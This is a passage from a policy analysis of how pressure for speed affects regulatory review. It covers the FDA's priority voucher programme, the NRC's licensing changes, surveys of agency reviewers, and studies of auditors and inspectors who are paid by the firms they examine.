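One person involved said key data on the pill's chemistry seemed missing and that managers pushed staff to keep going. When reviewers pointed out the gaps, a senior official reportedly told them they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound. The health department (HHS) declined to discuss the details but said reviewers could "adjust timelines as needed".

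This is the most direct sign that the programme lowered the standard of evidence as well as shortening the review, but it comes from a single anonymous source. Lilly may have supplied the data before the FDA approved the pill, Foundayo, on 1 April 2026. The shorter check is easier to confirm, because by February the plan in the staff briefing was to allow 14 to 21 days for it in voucher reviews generally, with some flexibility.

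### The record in numbers

The FDA first described the programme as a pilot of no more than five drugs, but it had awarded 18 vouchers by January 2026 and 22 by May. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) cites a Reuters count from November in which 12 of the 22 drugs had won approval and nine were still in the programme. The FDA had refused the other, bitopertin, a treatment for the rare disease porphyria.

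The Center for Science in the Public Interest (2026), a consumer group that opposes the programme, calculated how long the first seven approvals took, counting from the day the FDA announced each voucher.

| Product | Use | Voucher | Approval | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentin XR | Bacterial infections | 16 Oct 2025 | 9 Dec 2025 | 54 |
| Hernexeos | Lung cancer | 6 Nov 2025 | 26 Feb 2026 | 112 |
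| Tecvayli combination | Multiple myeloma | 15 Dec 2025 | 5 Mar 2026 | 80 |
| Wegovy, higher dose | Obesity | 6 Nov 2025 | 19 Mar 2026 | 133 |
| Foundayo | Obesity | 6 Nov 2025 | 1 Apr 2026 | 146 |
| Otarmeni | Genetic hearing loss | 16 Oct 2025 | 23 Apr 2026 | 189 |
| Bizengri | Bile duct cancer | 5 May 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 3 |

The 102-day average doesn't measure how long the reviews took, because it counts from the voucher award. FDA staff must have nearly finished reviewing Bizengri before it got a voucher, while a company with a much longer wait may have filed its application months after the award. The center asked the FDA to publish the time from filing to decision for each drug, which would show how long each review took.

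The promise of one to two months also left out part of the work. The plan in the staff briefing allowed 60 days for material that companies send in before the formal application, two to three weeks for the filing check, and 30 to 60 days for the review, a total of 104 to 141 days, or about three and a half to four and a half months. That is still a large saving, and Reuters found that the programme had brought several approvals forward by eight months or more.

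The drug centre attempted this while it was shrinking, with a fifth of its staff leaving in the year to January 2026. In Carpenter's figures from earlier decades, reviews were faster when there were more reviewers.

### The case for speed

A short review can be good if the evidence is clear, as Downing's finding on quick approvals suggests. Two people told the AP that reviewers recommended some of the early drugs themselves and deliberately chose ones they could vet quickly. The FDA gave the Tecvayli combination its voucher based on its late-stage trial. Augmentin XR is a long-established antibiotic that was approved so that it could be made in the United States.

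Drug makers also liked the earlier and more frequent contact with reviewers. Kate Rawson, an editor at the publisher Prevision Policy, told an industry meeting in June 2026 that the programme had removed "administrative dead space" between the end of a trial and the application, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *DIA*. Removing that delay does not reduce the scrutiny an application receives.

The FDA may not have needed a new programme to speed up these reviews. At least nine of the 22 drugs were already in another expedited or special programme. Since 2018, the agency has let makers of promising cancer drugs send in trial results as they become available, and Rawson thought the voucher scheme without its council looked much the same as that arrangement. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a health policy professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the voucher scheme "the worst of both worlds",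 with a serious risk of political influence and perhaps little practical gain (Kuntz (2026), in *FDA Shelves Fast-Track Drug Review Initiative*).

### The critics' case

Congress created the FDA's other fast routes and set the conditions for using them, but it never voted on the priority voucher programme. This is the first objection in Public Citizen's *Comments to the FDA about the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Pilot Program*. Dan Troy, the FDA's chief lawyer under President George W. Bush, disagreed, telling the AP that federal law gives the commissioner broad discretion over how the agency organises its reviews.

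The choice of drugs is harder to defend. A company could apply with a 350-word statement. The manual with the selection criteria came out after the FDA had picked 18 of the 22 drugs, and the Center for Science in the Public Interest could find no published reason for 13 of them. Ten belonged to companies that had made pricing deals with the White House. That overlap might mean little by itself, since large companies make many drugs and attract demands for price cuts, but Perrone also reports that staff had to rush to vet vouchers for Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk in time for a presidential news conference about their prices. In April 2026, Trump ordered the FDA to give vouchers to suitable psychedelic drugs, and three companies had them six days later.

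Even some of the companies became uneasy. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, citing the news site STAT, reports that Sanofi asked to withdraw its diabetes drug Tzield from the programme after the acting head of the drug centre, a political appointee, became involved in the review. A company that gives up a fast decision must expect the interference to harm it more than the delay would. A drug whose approval looks political may also face trouble under the next administration.

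Voucher reviews take staff away from other applications. The FDA's dermatology division had to work exclusively on bitopertin for a time, and still asked for an extension. American Action Forum's *Weekly Checkup* warned that concentrating staff this way could slow other reviews or burn out reviewers. The concern is reasonable, but nobody has published a count of the applications that were delayed.

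Peter Stein, who ran the FDA's office of new drugs until April 2025, said the two-month target was "almost like an insult to the FDA reviewers". He argued that a few months of review is not much to ask after seven to 12 years of development. Staff did slow some reviews. Reuters reported in January 2026 that the FDA had delayed two voucher drugs, partly over safety concerns that included a patient's death. The manual let review divisions ask for more time, so the deadline was less strict than the publicity suggested.

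Nobody can say yet whether the approved drugs are less safe. The center cites a study in which drugs from the FDA's older expedited routes had a 38 per cent higher rate of later safety changes to their labels, but those drugs often treat sicker patients. Twelve approvals are far too few for a similar comparison. About a third of the products in Downing's sample had a safety event within roughly a decade, so about four of these 12 might have one even if the FDA had reviewed them at its normal pace.

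### How the programme faded

Makary resigned in May 2026 after 13 months in office, and the FDA has awarded no vouchers since. At the public hearing on 4 June, industry speakers suggested improvements and several observers criticised the whole idea, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders offer suggestions for improving FDA's CNPV program*. In *Comments on the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Pilot Program* (2026), Lowell Schiller of the University of Southern California asked for clear rules on how the FDA selects and evaluates products. By late June, the FDA had disbanded the review council and dropped the word "Commissioner's" from the programme's name.

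On 12 November, Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the programme. One of its sources said FDA leaders had told companies they could still apply but that their applications would not advance. Career scientists were again in charge of the timetable for the nine remaining drugs. The council had not vetted the two most recent approvals, for high cholesterol and pancreatic cancer. HHS denied the report, saying the pilot was continuing and the FDA was using comments from the hearing to refine it. Rich Danker, a former assistant secretary at HHS, said officials were quietly phasing the programme out.

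None of the coverage attributes the end of the awards to a court, an inspector general or an act of Congress. The hearing probably wasn't decisive either, because the awards stopped before it took place and HHS was still reviewing the comments in November. Most likely, the programme depended on one official and lost momentum when he left. Troy had predicted in January that a programme based on a press release could disappear just as easily. The lack of a legal basis, which critics had seen as the programme's main fault, also made it easy to abandon.

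That is weak protection, since a new commissioner could bring the vouchers back the same way. The post is still empty. On 18 November, BioPharma Dive reported that the White House had withdrawn its nominee, Heidi Overton, which probably leaves the choice to a Democratic-controlled Senate (Gardner, 2026, *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton*). The Democrats may also investigate the vouchers, according to pharmaphorum's *Are Makary's priority review vouchers about to be canned?* (2026). An inquiry could obtain the council's minutes, which record each vote, and compare the votes with the review teams' recommendations.

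### The order to the nuclear regulator

Unlike the voucher programme, which was based on a web page, the changes still under way at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) are based on a law and a presidential order.

Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 with support from both parties. The act required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to include efficient licensing that does not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. Safety remains the legal standard, but the commission now has a second aim that outsiders can measure more easily than safety.

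Executive Order 14300, which Trump signed on 23 May 2025, makes the competitiveness argument explicitly. It presents nuclear power as a way to escape dependence on geopolitical rivals and supply industries such as artificial intelligence, and aims to restore American leadership in nuclear energy. It criticises the NRC for guarding against remote risks without counting the economic and geopolitical harm caused by caution. In effect, the President was telling the regulator to include the national gain in its approval threshold.

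The order called for a final decision within 18 months on a new reactor and within a year on the continued operation of an existing one. It also directed the NRC to reconsider how it judges the risk from radiation. Regulators assume that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose, with no safe level. One common estimate is a 5 per cent risk of fatal cancer per sievert. If 100,000 people each received 1 millisievert, the NRC's yearly limit for a member of the public, that estimate would predict 100,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 5 deaths. If doses that small are harmless, there would be none. Studies can hardly detect a difference of five deaths, because around 20,000 of those people will die of cancer anyway.

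Scientists disagree about low doses, and protecting people from a harmless dose wastes money. But in 2021 the NRC had rejected petitions to abandon the radiation model, and the order declared it unsound before the staff had re-examined it. An instruction about the model bears on what reviewers find, unlike a deadline, which only limits their time.

The commission is also less independent of the White House than it used to be. Congress created it in 1974 by breaking up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In February 2025, Trump put independent agencies' rules under White House review, and a final rule that the NRC issued in October 2026 includes a section on that review. In June 2025, he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman, who said there was no cause. The commissioners still vote on licences, but they now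 have reason to think they could lose their jobs over an unwelcome vote.

### How slow was the old review?

The complaint about delay has merit. NuScale, which designs small reactors, applied for certification of its first design at the end of 2016, and the NRC finished certifying it in January 2023. The commission bills applicants by the hour, so a longer review also costs the company more.

Yet review was seldom the longest delay. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for a licence for two new reactors in 2008 and received it in 2012, but the second reactor entered service only in 2024. Two reactors in South Carolina also received licences in 2012, and their owners abandoned them half-built in 2017 after costs soared. A faster review would have saved these projects months or a few years, but construction took up most of their schedules.

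The NRC has since shown that it can work faster under its existing safety standard. In December 2025, it finished its safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming about 18 months after accepting the application, rather than the 27 months it had originally planned. The review was for a construction permit, and TerraPower will need a separate licence to run the plant.

It will take much longer to find out whether faster licensing is as safe. Suppose a severe accident happens on average once in 10,000 years of reactor operation, and weaker review doubles that risk. Ten new reactors running for ten years would then have an expected 0.02 accidents instead of 0.01. Either way, there would almost certainly be no accidents, so a clean record would be very weak evidence that faster licensing is as safe.

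### Borrowed tests, shorter hearings and fewer outside reviews

On the same day as the order to the NRC, Trump told the Energy Department to let companies build test reactors outside its national laboratories under the department's own authority, without an NRC licence. The department inherited the old Atomic Energy Commission's job of promoting nuclear power, so the order partly undoes Congress's 1974 separation of promotion from regulation.

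In October 2026, the NRC linked the two routes by finalising a rule that lets companies use results from reactor demonstrations at the Energy Department or the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) in applications for commercial reactors. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), which carries the commission's release, calls the rule the first major change to reactor regulations under the order. Applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety.

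The rule carries the same risk as Europe's reliance on American certification of the 737 MAX. The list of differences will guard against that risk only if NRC staff have time to question it.

A week later, the commission finalised new rules for the hearings in which the public can contest a licence. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that the new schedule allows about a year for most cases. Earlier hearings often took years. Hearings will now begin as soon as the commission agrees to hear an objection, instead of after its staff finish their technical review. Objections may therefore reach reviewers while they can still act on them. But opponents will have to start arguing before they can read the staff's conclusions, which is harder for a local group than for a company that knows its own design.

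In July 2026, the NRC also proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). In November, it changed the role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts that Congress established to advise the commission on reactor hazards. The 2025 order had called for cutting the committee's work to the minimum the law requires. Under the new rule, the committee will concentrate on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

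The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change. Its members can add more to the review of an unfamiliar design than to that of a copy of a known one. However, someone has to decide which designs count as novel, and a company in a hurry has an incentive to argue that its reactor doesn't. The NRC made the change through a direct final rule, a procedure that agencies generally reserve for changes they expect nobody to oppose.

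## Surveys: what reviewers say about pressure

Only a few FDA employees described the voucher reviews to reporters. Surveys cover more people, who all answer the same questions. Since 1998, campaign groups, an inspector general and the agencies themselves have surveyed technical staff at the FDA, the EPA and the FAA.

The survey questions cover three problems that are easy to confuse: too little time, pressure to change a conclusion, and fear of speaking up. A regulator can ease the lack of time by hiring, but extra staff won't help a reviewer whose manager wants a different conclusion.

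### Who asked whom

*FDA Medical Officers Report Lower Standards Permit Dangerous Drug Approvals* (Lurie and Wolfe, 1998) presents a survey by the consumer group Public Citizen of the doctors who review drug trials at the FDA. *FDA's Review Process for New Drug Applications* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2003) presents the results of an official survey of staff at the FDA's drug centre, carried out in late 2002. The centre's director had asked for the inquiry.

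The Union of Concerned Scientists (2006), a campaigning nonprofit, worked with PEER to survey scientists across the FDA, including those who deal with food and medical devices. It repeated many of the questions in 2011 and published the results in *Voices of Scientists at the FDA* (2012).

After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA hired the research organisation Mitre to survey its Aviation Safety division. Mitre ran the survey between October 2019 and February 2020, and also held focus groups and interviewed 17 executives and union leaders, according to FlightGlobal (2020).

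| Survey | Staff asked | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lurie and Wolfe, 1998 | 172 FDA medical officers | 53 | 31% |
| HHS Office of Inspector General, 2002 | About 846 FDA drug reviewers | 401 | 47% |
| Union of Concerned Scientists, 2006 | 5,918 FDA scientists | 997 | 17% |
| Union of Concerned Scientists, 2011 | 7,043 FDA scientists | 997 | 14% |
| Mitre for the FAA, 2019–2020 | 7,100 Aviation Safety staff | About 1,800 | 25% |

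The FAA's division also licenses pilots and oversees airlines, so many of its respondents had probably never certified an aircraft.

### Too little time

In the inspector general's survey, 58 per cent of FDA reviewers said six months was too short to review a priority drug, and 25 per cent said ten months was too short for a standard one. Among those with at least five years at the agency, 40 per cent thought the process had become worse at allowing in-depth, science-based review, mainly for lack of time.

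In Public Citizen's earlier survey, 34 of the 38 medical officers who compared the pressure to work quickly with the period before 1995 said it had grown. Twelve said the FDA had been too quick to approve drugs they had reviewed, 25 in all. One wrote that rapid approval often meant accepting "on faith" that a company had assigned patients to treatments at random. Others welcomed the faster pace. One called it "long overdue" and doubted that it had compromised safety, and another said accelerated approvals in their division had produced a measurable health benefit.

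The HHS Office of Inspector General interpreted the complaints cautiously. It had not looked for evidence of harm to the public, and reviewers said in interviews that they did not think they were ignoring key information to meet deadlines. In the survey, 78 per cent were confident in the FDA's decisions about whether drugs work, and 64 per cent were confident in its decisions about safety.

The inquiry also helps explain why drugs reviewed under a deadline went to advisory committees less often. Several reviewers estimated that preparing and holding a committee meeting took about two months, and managers said the deadlines could discourage them from calling one. Meetings on drug applications fell from 40 in 1998 to 23 in 2001. Companies were also filing fewer applications, but the share of approved drugs that had gone to a committee fell too, from 19 to 12 per cent.

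Some of the lost time was the companies' fault. Nine in ten reviewers said they spent time reorganising data in applications, and some thought the FDA accepted applications it should have turned away. The inspector general recommended rejecting poor applications and considering an extra month or two to review standard drugs, or any drug for which the FDA called an advisory committee. The FDA broadly agreed with the findings. It was about to receive higher user fees, and its drug centre expected to use them to hire almost 300 more people.

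### Pressure to change a conclusion

The figure of 18 per cent appears in two of the surveys but measures different things. In the inspector general's survey, 18 per cent of respondents said they had felt pressure to approve a drug, or recommend its approval, despite reservations about its safety, effectiveness or quality. In the 2006 survey, 18 per cent said someone had asked them, for non-scientific reasons, to inappropriately exclude or alter information or conclusions in an FDA scientific document.

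The second figure, 18 per cent, depends on which answers are counted. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *2006 UCS and PEER Survey of U.S. Food and Drug Administration Scientists* (2006), 10 people answered "frequently", 59 "occasionally", 76 "seldom" and 642 "never", while another 178 said the question did not apply to them. The 18 per cent includes the "seldom" answers and leaves out the 178. Including those 178 people lowers the figure to 15 per cent. If they are left out and only "frequently" and "occasionally" are counted, it is 9 per cent.

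In the same survey, a larger share of respondents, 60 per cent, knew of cases in which commercial interests had inappropriately changed an FDA decision or tried to. This figure is less informative because it doesn't measure how common such cases were. Hundreds of people could have answered yes because of a single notorious case.

Lurie and Wolfe asked about particular events instead. Thirteen of their 53 respondents said a supervisor had asked them to change their opinion, on a total of 18 occasions in three years. Nine of the 13 said which way they had been asked to change it, and for seven it was towards approval. Eight respondents said superiors had told them not to present their own opinion or data to an advisory committee when this might have hurt a drug's chances of approval. If these accounts are accurate, managers were weakening the committees as a safeguard, because the outside experts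 on them need to hear the doubts of the people who know the data best.

Some of these requests may have been reasonable. One medical officer thought in retrospect that the instruction had improved the scientific quality of the presentation. Another reported arguing often with supervisors but not feeling pressured, and judged that each side was right about half the time. We can't tell from a survey answer whether a supervisor was correcting a mistake or protecting a company.

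Managers can also bypass reviewers without pressuring them. One medical officer wrote that superiors "just ignore our opinion and write their own memo". That reviewer could still reach and record a finding, but the superiors made the decision.

The 1998 survey also asked medical officers to compare safety and effectiveness standards with those before 1995. Of the 36 who did, 17 said standards were lower, 13 about the same and six higher. Nineteen respondents said the FDA had approved a total of 27 drugs against their judgement, while five said it had wrongly refused a total of six. Falling standards could explain this imbalance, but so could reviewers always being more cautious than their managers. Nobody had asked the same questions before the 1992 user fee law, so there is no baseline.

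Chemistry World's *Hundreds of EPA researchers say they were told to alter their work* describes a later survey of EPA scientists by the Union of Concerned Scientists. Among those with more than ten years at the agency, 43 per cent said interference had been more common in the past five years than in the five before, and 4 per cent said it had been less common. These answers relied on memory, which may exaggerate the trend because recent disputes are easier to recall. Science News' *Scientific Interference* reports that some EPA scientists also said managers had stopped them from publishing or had temporarily held back data.

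FAA staff described outside pressure that reached them through their own managers. According to employees in *FAA employees report industry pressure, question agency safety push in survey* (Shepardson, 2020), companies take a dispute to senior leaders or Congress when staff seem to be "getting in their way". Employees also described an "unwritten code" to be "liberal-minded" rather than conservative in judging risk. EPA managers had similarly used "conservative" as a criticism.

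In the FAA's survey, 49 per cent of respondents disagreed that the agency makes data-driven safety decisions regardless of external pressure. Bloomberg News' *FAA safety specialists say agency managers have pro-Boeing bias* (2020) reported that only 39 per cent thought industry had an appropriate level of influence on those decisions. These are opinions about the agency as a whole, so they don't show how many respondents had experienced pressure themselves.

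In 2019, Boeing asked the engineers who approve its designs on the FAA's behalf more directly about pressure, and 44 per cent reported undue pressure from management, according to AviationPros' *Boeing Reports Safety Oversight Improved, Though Some Engineers Remain Wary*. In a later survey, 49 per cent said management interference had eased, 45 per cent saw no change and 6 per cent thought it was worse.

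### Fear of speaking up

In the 2006 FDA survey, 36 per cent of respondents said they could not openly express concerns about public health inside the agency without fear of retaliation, and 40 per cent said they could not do so outside it. The inspector general had asked a milder question about how far the work environment allowed differing scientific opinions. PEER's *FDA Scientist Survey Summary* reports that 29 per cent said it allowed them to a great extent, 50 per cent to some extent, and 21 per cent to a small extent or not at all. In addition, 38 per cent saw few or no adequate procedures for resolving scientific disagreements.

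Reluctance to disagree also affects the written record. The inspector general examined the files on all 15 drugs with new active ingredients that the drug centre approved in fiscal 2001 and found one documented disagreement. Reviewers may have agreed about the other 14, but when a fifth of staff see little room for dissent, a file with no recorded disagreement is weak evidence that everyone was satisfied. Investigators who rely on such files, as they did in the EPA retaliation cases, may miss disputes that nobody wrote down.

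By 2011, about three-quarters of the FDA staff who responded thought the agency was protecting public health effectively, up from half in 2006. The number who feared retaliation for speaking openly inside the agency fell from 357 to 244, though this comparison is less reliable because the question had changed from concerns about "public health" to concerns about the agency's "mission-driven work". But fewer respondents than in 2006 thought that FDA decisions were consistent with the agency's own scientific findings.

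The FAA's results show why surveys should ask separately about fear of speaking up. About 69 per cent of respondents were comfortable reporting safety concerns, yet half doubted that decisions were free of outside pressure. Staff may feel safe raising a problem and still expect managers to do nothing. In response, the FAA promised a confidential reporting scheme, which mainly addresses the fear of speaking up.

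### How far to trust the answers

When the first Union of Concerned Scientists survey appeared, an FDA spokeswoman called it "highly unscientific", complained of leading questions, and said it was unclear how many respondents took part in scientific decisions. Her last point had some basis, since 178 respondents had said the question about altering documents didn't apply to them. The FAA's administrator, Steve Dickson, responded very differently to his own agency's survey, telling Congress it was "completely unacceptable" that some employees doubted anyone took their safety concerns seriously.

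The low response rate is the most serious weakness, because angry employees may be more likely to fill in a questionnaire, particularly one from a group known for criticising the agency. Lurie and Wolfe replied that people who wanted to defend the FDA also had a reason to respond, and that fear of reprisals may have kept critics from responding. Nobody knows whether critics or defenders were more likely to respond.

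They also argued that non-response can't inflate a count of events. That is correct about non-response, so a cautious reading of the FDA surveys of 1998, 2002 and 2006 would assume that everyone who did not answer had experienced nothing. On that assumption, at least 13 of 172 medical officers (8 per cent) had been asked to change their opinion, and about 72 of 846 drug reviewers (9 per cent) had felt pressure to approve a drug they had doubts about. The figure for altering documents falls to 145 of 5,918 scientists (2 per cent), partly because that survey covered many people who don't review products. These minimums still depend on respondents having described events accurately.

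Better evidence comes from a survey that the FDA's drug centre ran itself in September 2000. Of 188 randomly chosen reviewers, 72 per cent replied, and a third of those who replied did not feel comfortable expressing a differing opinion. The centre had no obvious reason to make the agency look bad, and with such a high response rate, self-selection can't explain much of the result. So although Public Citizen and the Union of Concerned Scientists both campaign for stricter regulation, their findings on dissent are unlikely to be due only to who ran the surveys.

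Some survey categories are too broad, however. In 2011, 338 scientists reported personally experiencing "interference" in the previous year. Of these, 309 cited companies withholding safety information from the FDA, which is serious but isn't pressure on a reviewer.

### Where the pressure comes from

None of the published questions mentions foreign competition. Public Citizen gave medical officers a list of possible sources of the pressure for speed. Of the 38 who answered, 26 chose the drug centre's leadership, 19 chose Congress and 18 chose the drug industry. Most of the remaining choices were more junior managers. The inspector general's report does not identify who exerted the pressure it found, as Public Citizen pointed out. Later surveys asked about political and business influence in general.

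Even with a better list, a survey might not identify a competitiveness argument. A minister who worries about China may press an agency head, who sets a shorter target that a division director enforces. The reviewer will name the director as the source of pressure. FAA engineers would have felt Airbus's lead over Boeing through Boeing's complaints about production deadlines. A survey could come closer to identifying the argument by asking whether a manager had ever cited a foreign rival as a reason to finish sooner or accept weaker evidence. All the surveys here also predate the FDA's vouchers and the 2025 order to the NRC.

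### Early warnings and refused requests

Safety withdrawals and boxed warnings can take a decade to accumulate, but staff can report a problem within months. In the inspector general's survey, two-thirds of FDA reviewers were only somewhat confident, or not at all confident, that the agency adequately monitored drugs already on sale. The report came out in March 2003, 18 months before Merck withdrew Vioxx over heart attacks and strokes. The survey did not single out Vioxx, but the reviewers' doubts concerned the part of the system that would come under scrutiny. The FAA's survey, by contrast, began after both 737 MAX crashes, so its warning could help only with later aircraft.

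Surveys can also record pressure that failed. If a manager asks a reviewer to drop a finding and the reviewer refuses, the product's later safety record will show nothing unusual. The 1998 and 2006 questions covered such requests whatever the reviewer did next. They did not cover how often reviewers gave in, so the results can't show how well reviewers kept their independence. A follow-up question about what happened to the finding would have provided that information.

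Regular surveys are more useful than a single one after a disaster, because they provide a baseline. *The Development and Implementation of a Safety Culture Survey* (Worthington, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes how Congress's 2020 aircraft certification law led the FAA to develop its own safety-culture survey. The FAA's first follow-up, in 2022, used a general workplace-culture questionnaire that some staff found long and hard to relate to their work, and 30 per cent replied. For the 2023 version, the FAA wrote more than 80 questions about safety but gave each person a random 20, which took under eight minutes on average. A neutral outside body collected the answers anonymously, and the response rate rose to 37 per cent.

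*Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (National Academies, 2024) reports that FAA officials concluded from the 2023 survey results that employees felt free to speak up, but that leaders needed to explain their decisions better. This is encouraging, although it is the officials' own interpretation and most staff did not respond. The NRC's periodic surveys have had much higher response rates, at 70 per cent or more. Those earlier results would be a good baseline for measuring how the 2025 order has affected the agency's reviewers, if the next survey keeps the same questions and as many people feel safe answering them.

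## Experiments and field tests: who chooses and pays the examiner

Researchers can study how pressure affects an examiner's findings by changing who chooses and pays the examiner and then comparing the reports. This gets closer to an answer than a survey, which can count the reviewers who felt pressure but can't show what they would have found without it. The best test of this kind took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where private auditors measure factory pollution. Most of the other evidence also comes from private examiners, such as garages that test cars, agencies that rate bonds and firms that certify medical devices. These examiners compete for clients, which is different from competition between nations.

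### How Gujarat's factories hired their auditors

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants. Under a scheme that the state's High Court introduced in 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily must submit an audit every year. Each plant picks and pays its own audit firm. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the air and the wastewater, and send their report to the plant and the board.

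The scheme had strong protections on paper. The board recertified audit teams every two years and could disqualify any that filed false reports. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could not keep the same client for more than three years in a row.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these protections had little effect. Plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly $800 for a typical textile plant. Plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as $200. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported. The board thought the audits were too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them.

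### The trial

Working with the board, Duflo and colleagues randomly placed about half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat under a reformed system for 2009 and 2010. It made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
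- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table, calculated from the paper's estimates, compares what auditors reported with what the colleges found.

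| Readings within the legal limit | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to repeat checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. For airborne particles, auditors under the old system reported that 73 per cent of plants were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges' repeat checks found only 19 per cent of plants in that range and 59 per cent above the limit. If the plants had really kept their emissions just below the limit, the repeat checks would have shown the same cluster, so the auditors had probably made up many of their figures.

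In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants where the client had not chosen them. The result is therefore not explained by better auditors joining the reformed system.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The drop was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. This fits how the board punished offenders. It issued a closure notice or cut off the power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases when a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent when it was over ten times the limit. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The estimated fall is also sensitive to a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings roughly halves it.

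### Four changes in one package

Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each change contributed, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. The 473 plants were too few to test the changes separately. They also expected some of the changes to fail alone. An auditor could pocket a higher fee if nobody checked the readings. Checks would do less if plants still chose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would still win business. Random assignment would help little if the fee was too low to pay for the measurements.

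When the accuracy bonus began at the start of the second year, reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, while reports under the old system stayed flat. This suggests that paying for accuracy helped in its own right, although something else could have changed at the same time. The repeat checks may have mattered too, but the evidence is weaker. Auditors who had recently had a reading checked at a plant under the old system began to report more accurately at such plants.

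Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits, but they had to make strong assumptions about the harm from pollution. The trial also lasted only two years, and they warn that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

In a companion paper, the same team found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even under the old system. Some plants apparently valued an honest audit, but too few to keep audits honest across the market. In *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the research funder 3ie credits the trial's influence partly to the board's involvement from the start. 3ie also says the researchers kept promoting the findings to Indian agencies and the EPA.

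### Garages that compete for drivers

Car emission tests provide much larger samples, though without random assignment. Many American states license private garages to do the tests, and most of these garages also sell repairs. A driver wants to pass, and can go elsewhere next year if the car fails.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixes the price of a test, so stations can't compete by charging less. The average pass rate was 93 per cent, and each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a station's rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. That is small, but only 7 per cent of cars fail, so each additional rival would lead a station to pass about one in every 100 cars that it should have failed.

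The pattern suggests that stations were bending the rules to keep customers. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles did not become more lenient when there were more stations nearby. New stations, which had to win customers, responded about four times as strongly to rivals as established ones did. Nearly all of the effect came from cars built before 2001, whose results were easier to manipulate because a mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes, and the rules let these older cars pass with more of their self-checks unfinished.

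Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, found a far larger effect in Chile, where the government decides how many firms may test cars in each area. About half of the areas had only one. Using 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old, they measured what happened when the government let in another firm. They compared their result with the New York study and an earlier one from California.

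| Place | Change in competition | Pass rate before | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | One more rival within 0.2 miles | 93% | Under 0.1 points |
| California | One or more rivals in the same small postal area | 78.4% | 1.8 points |
| Chile, emissions part of the test | A new firm enters the area | 90% | About 5 points |

In Chile, a 5-point rise in pass rates meant that existing stations rejected half as many polluting cars as before. A new rival's effect was strongest where one firm had no competitors before, and further rivals added little. Barahona and colleagues think this explains the small American figures, because most stations in New York and California already had plenty of competition. Pass rates in Chile began to rise at least six months before the new rival opened, perhaps because stations wanted to become known for easy passes.

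After a new firm entered, air pollution in the area rose by about 20 per cent, but there was no detectable change in traffic accidents. The only measured benefit to drivers was that inspections became 26 per cent quicker, which may mean that inspectors took less care. Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each area to a single firm or, alternatively, assigning drivers to stations and charging those who want to switch. The second option would weaken the client's choice much as random assignment did in Gujarat.

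Raising the legal standard may not help if examiners want to please their clients. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder studied a state that tightened its emission limits. More than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the change took effect.

### A third credit-rating agency

A credit rating estimates how likely a borrower is to default. Companies that issue bonds pay for their own ratings, and a better rating lets them borrow more cheaply. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the business until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch's share of ratings grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

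Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used the fact that Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others. Where its market share was higher, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings were less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one version of the analysis, companies with low ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with high ratings when Fitch's share was small, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was large.

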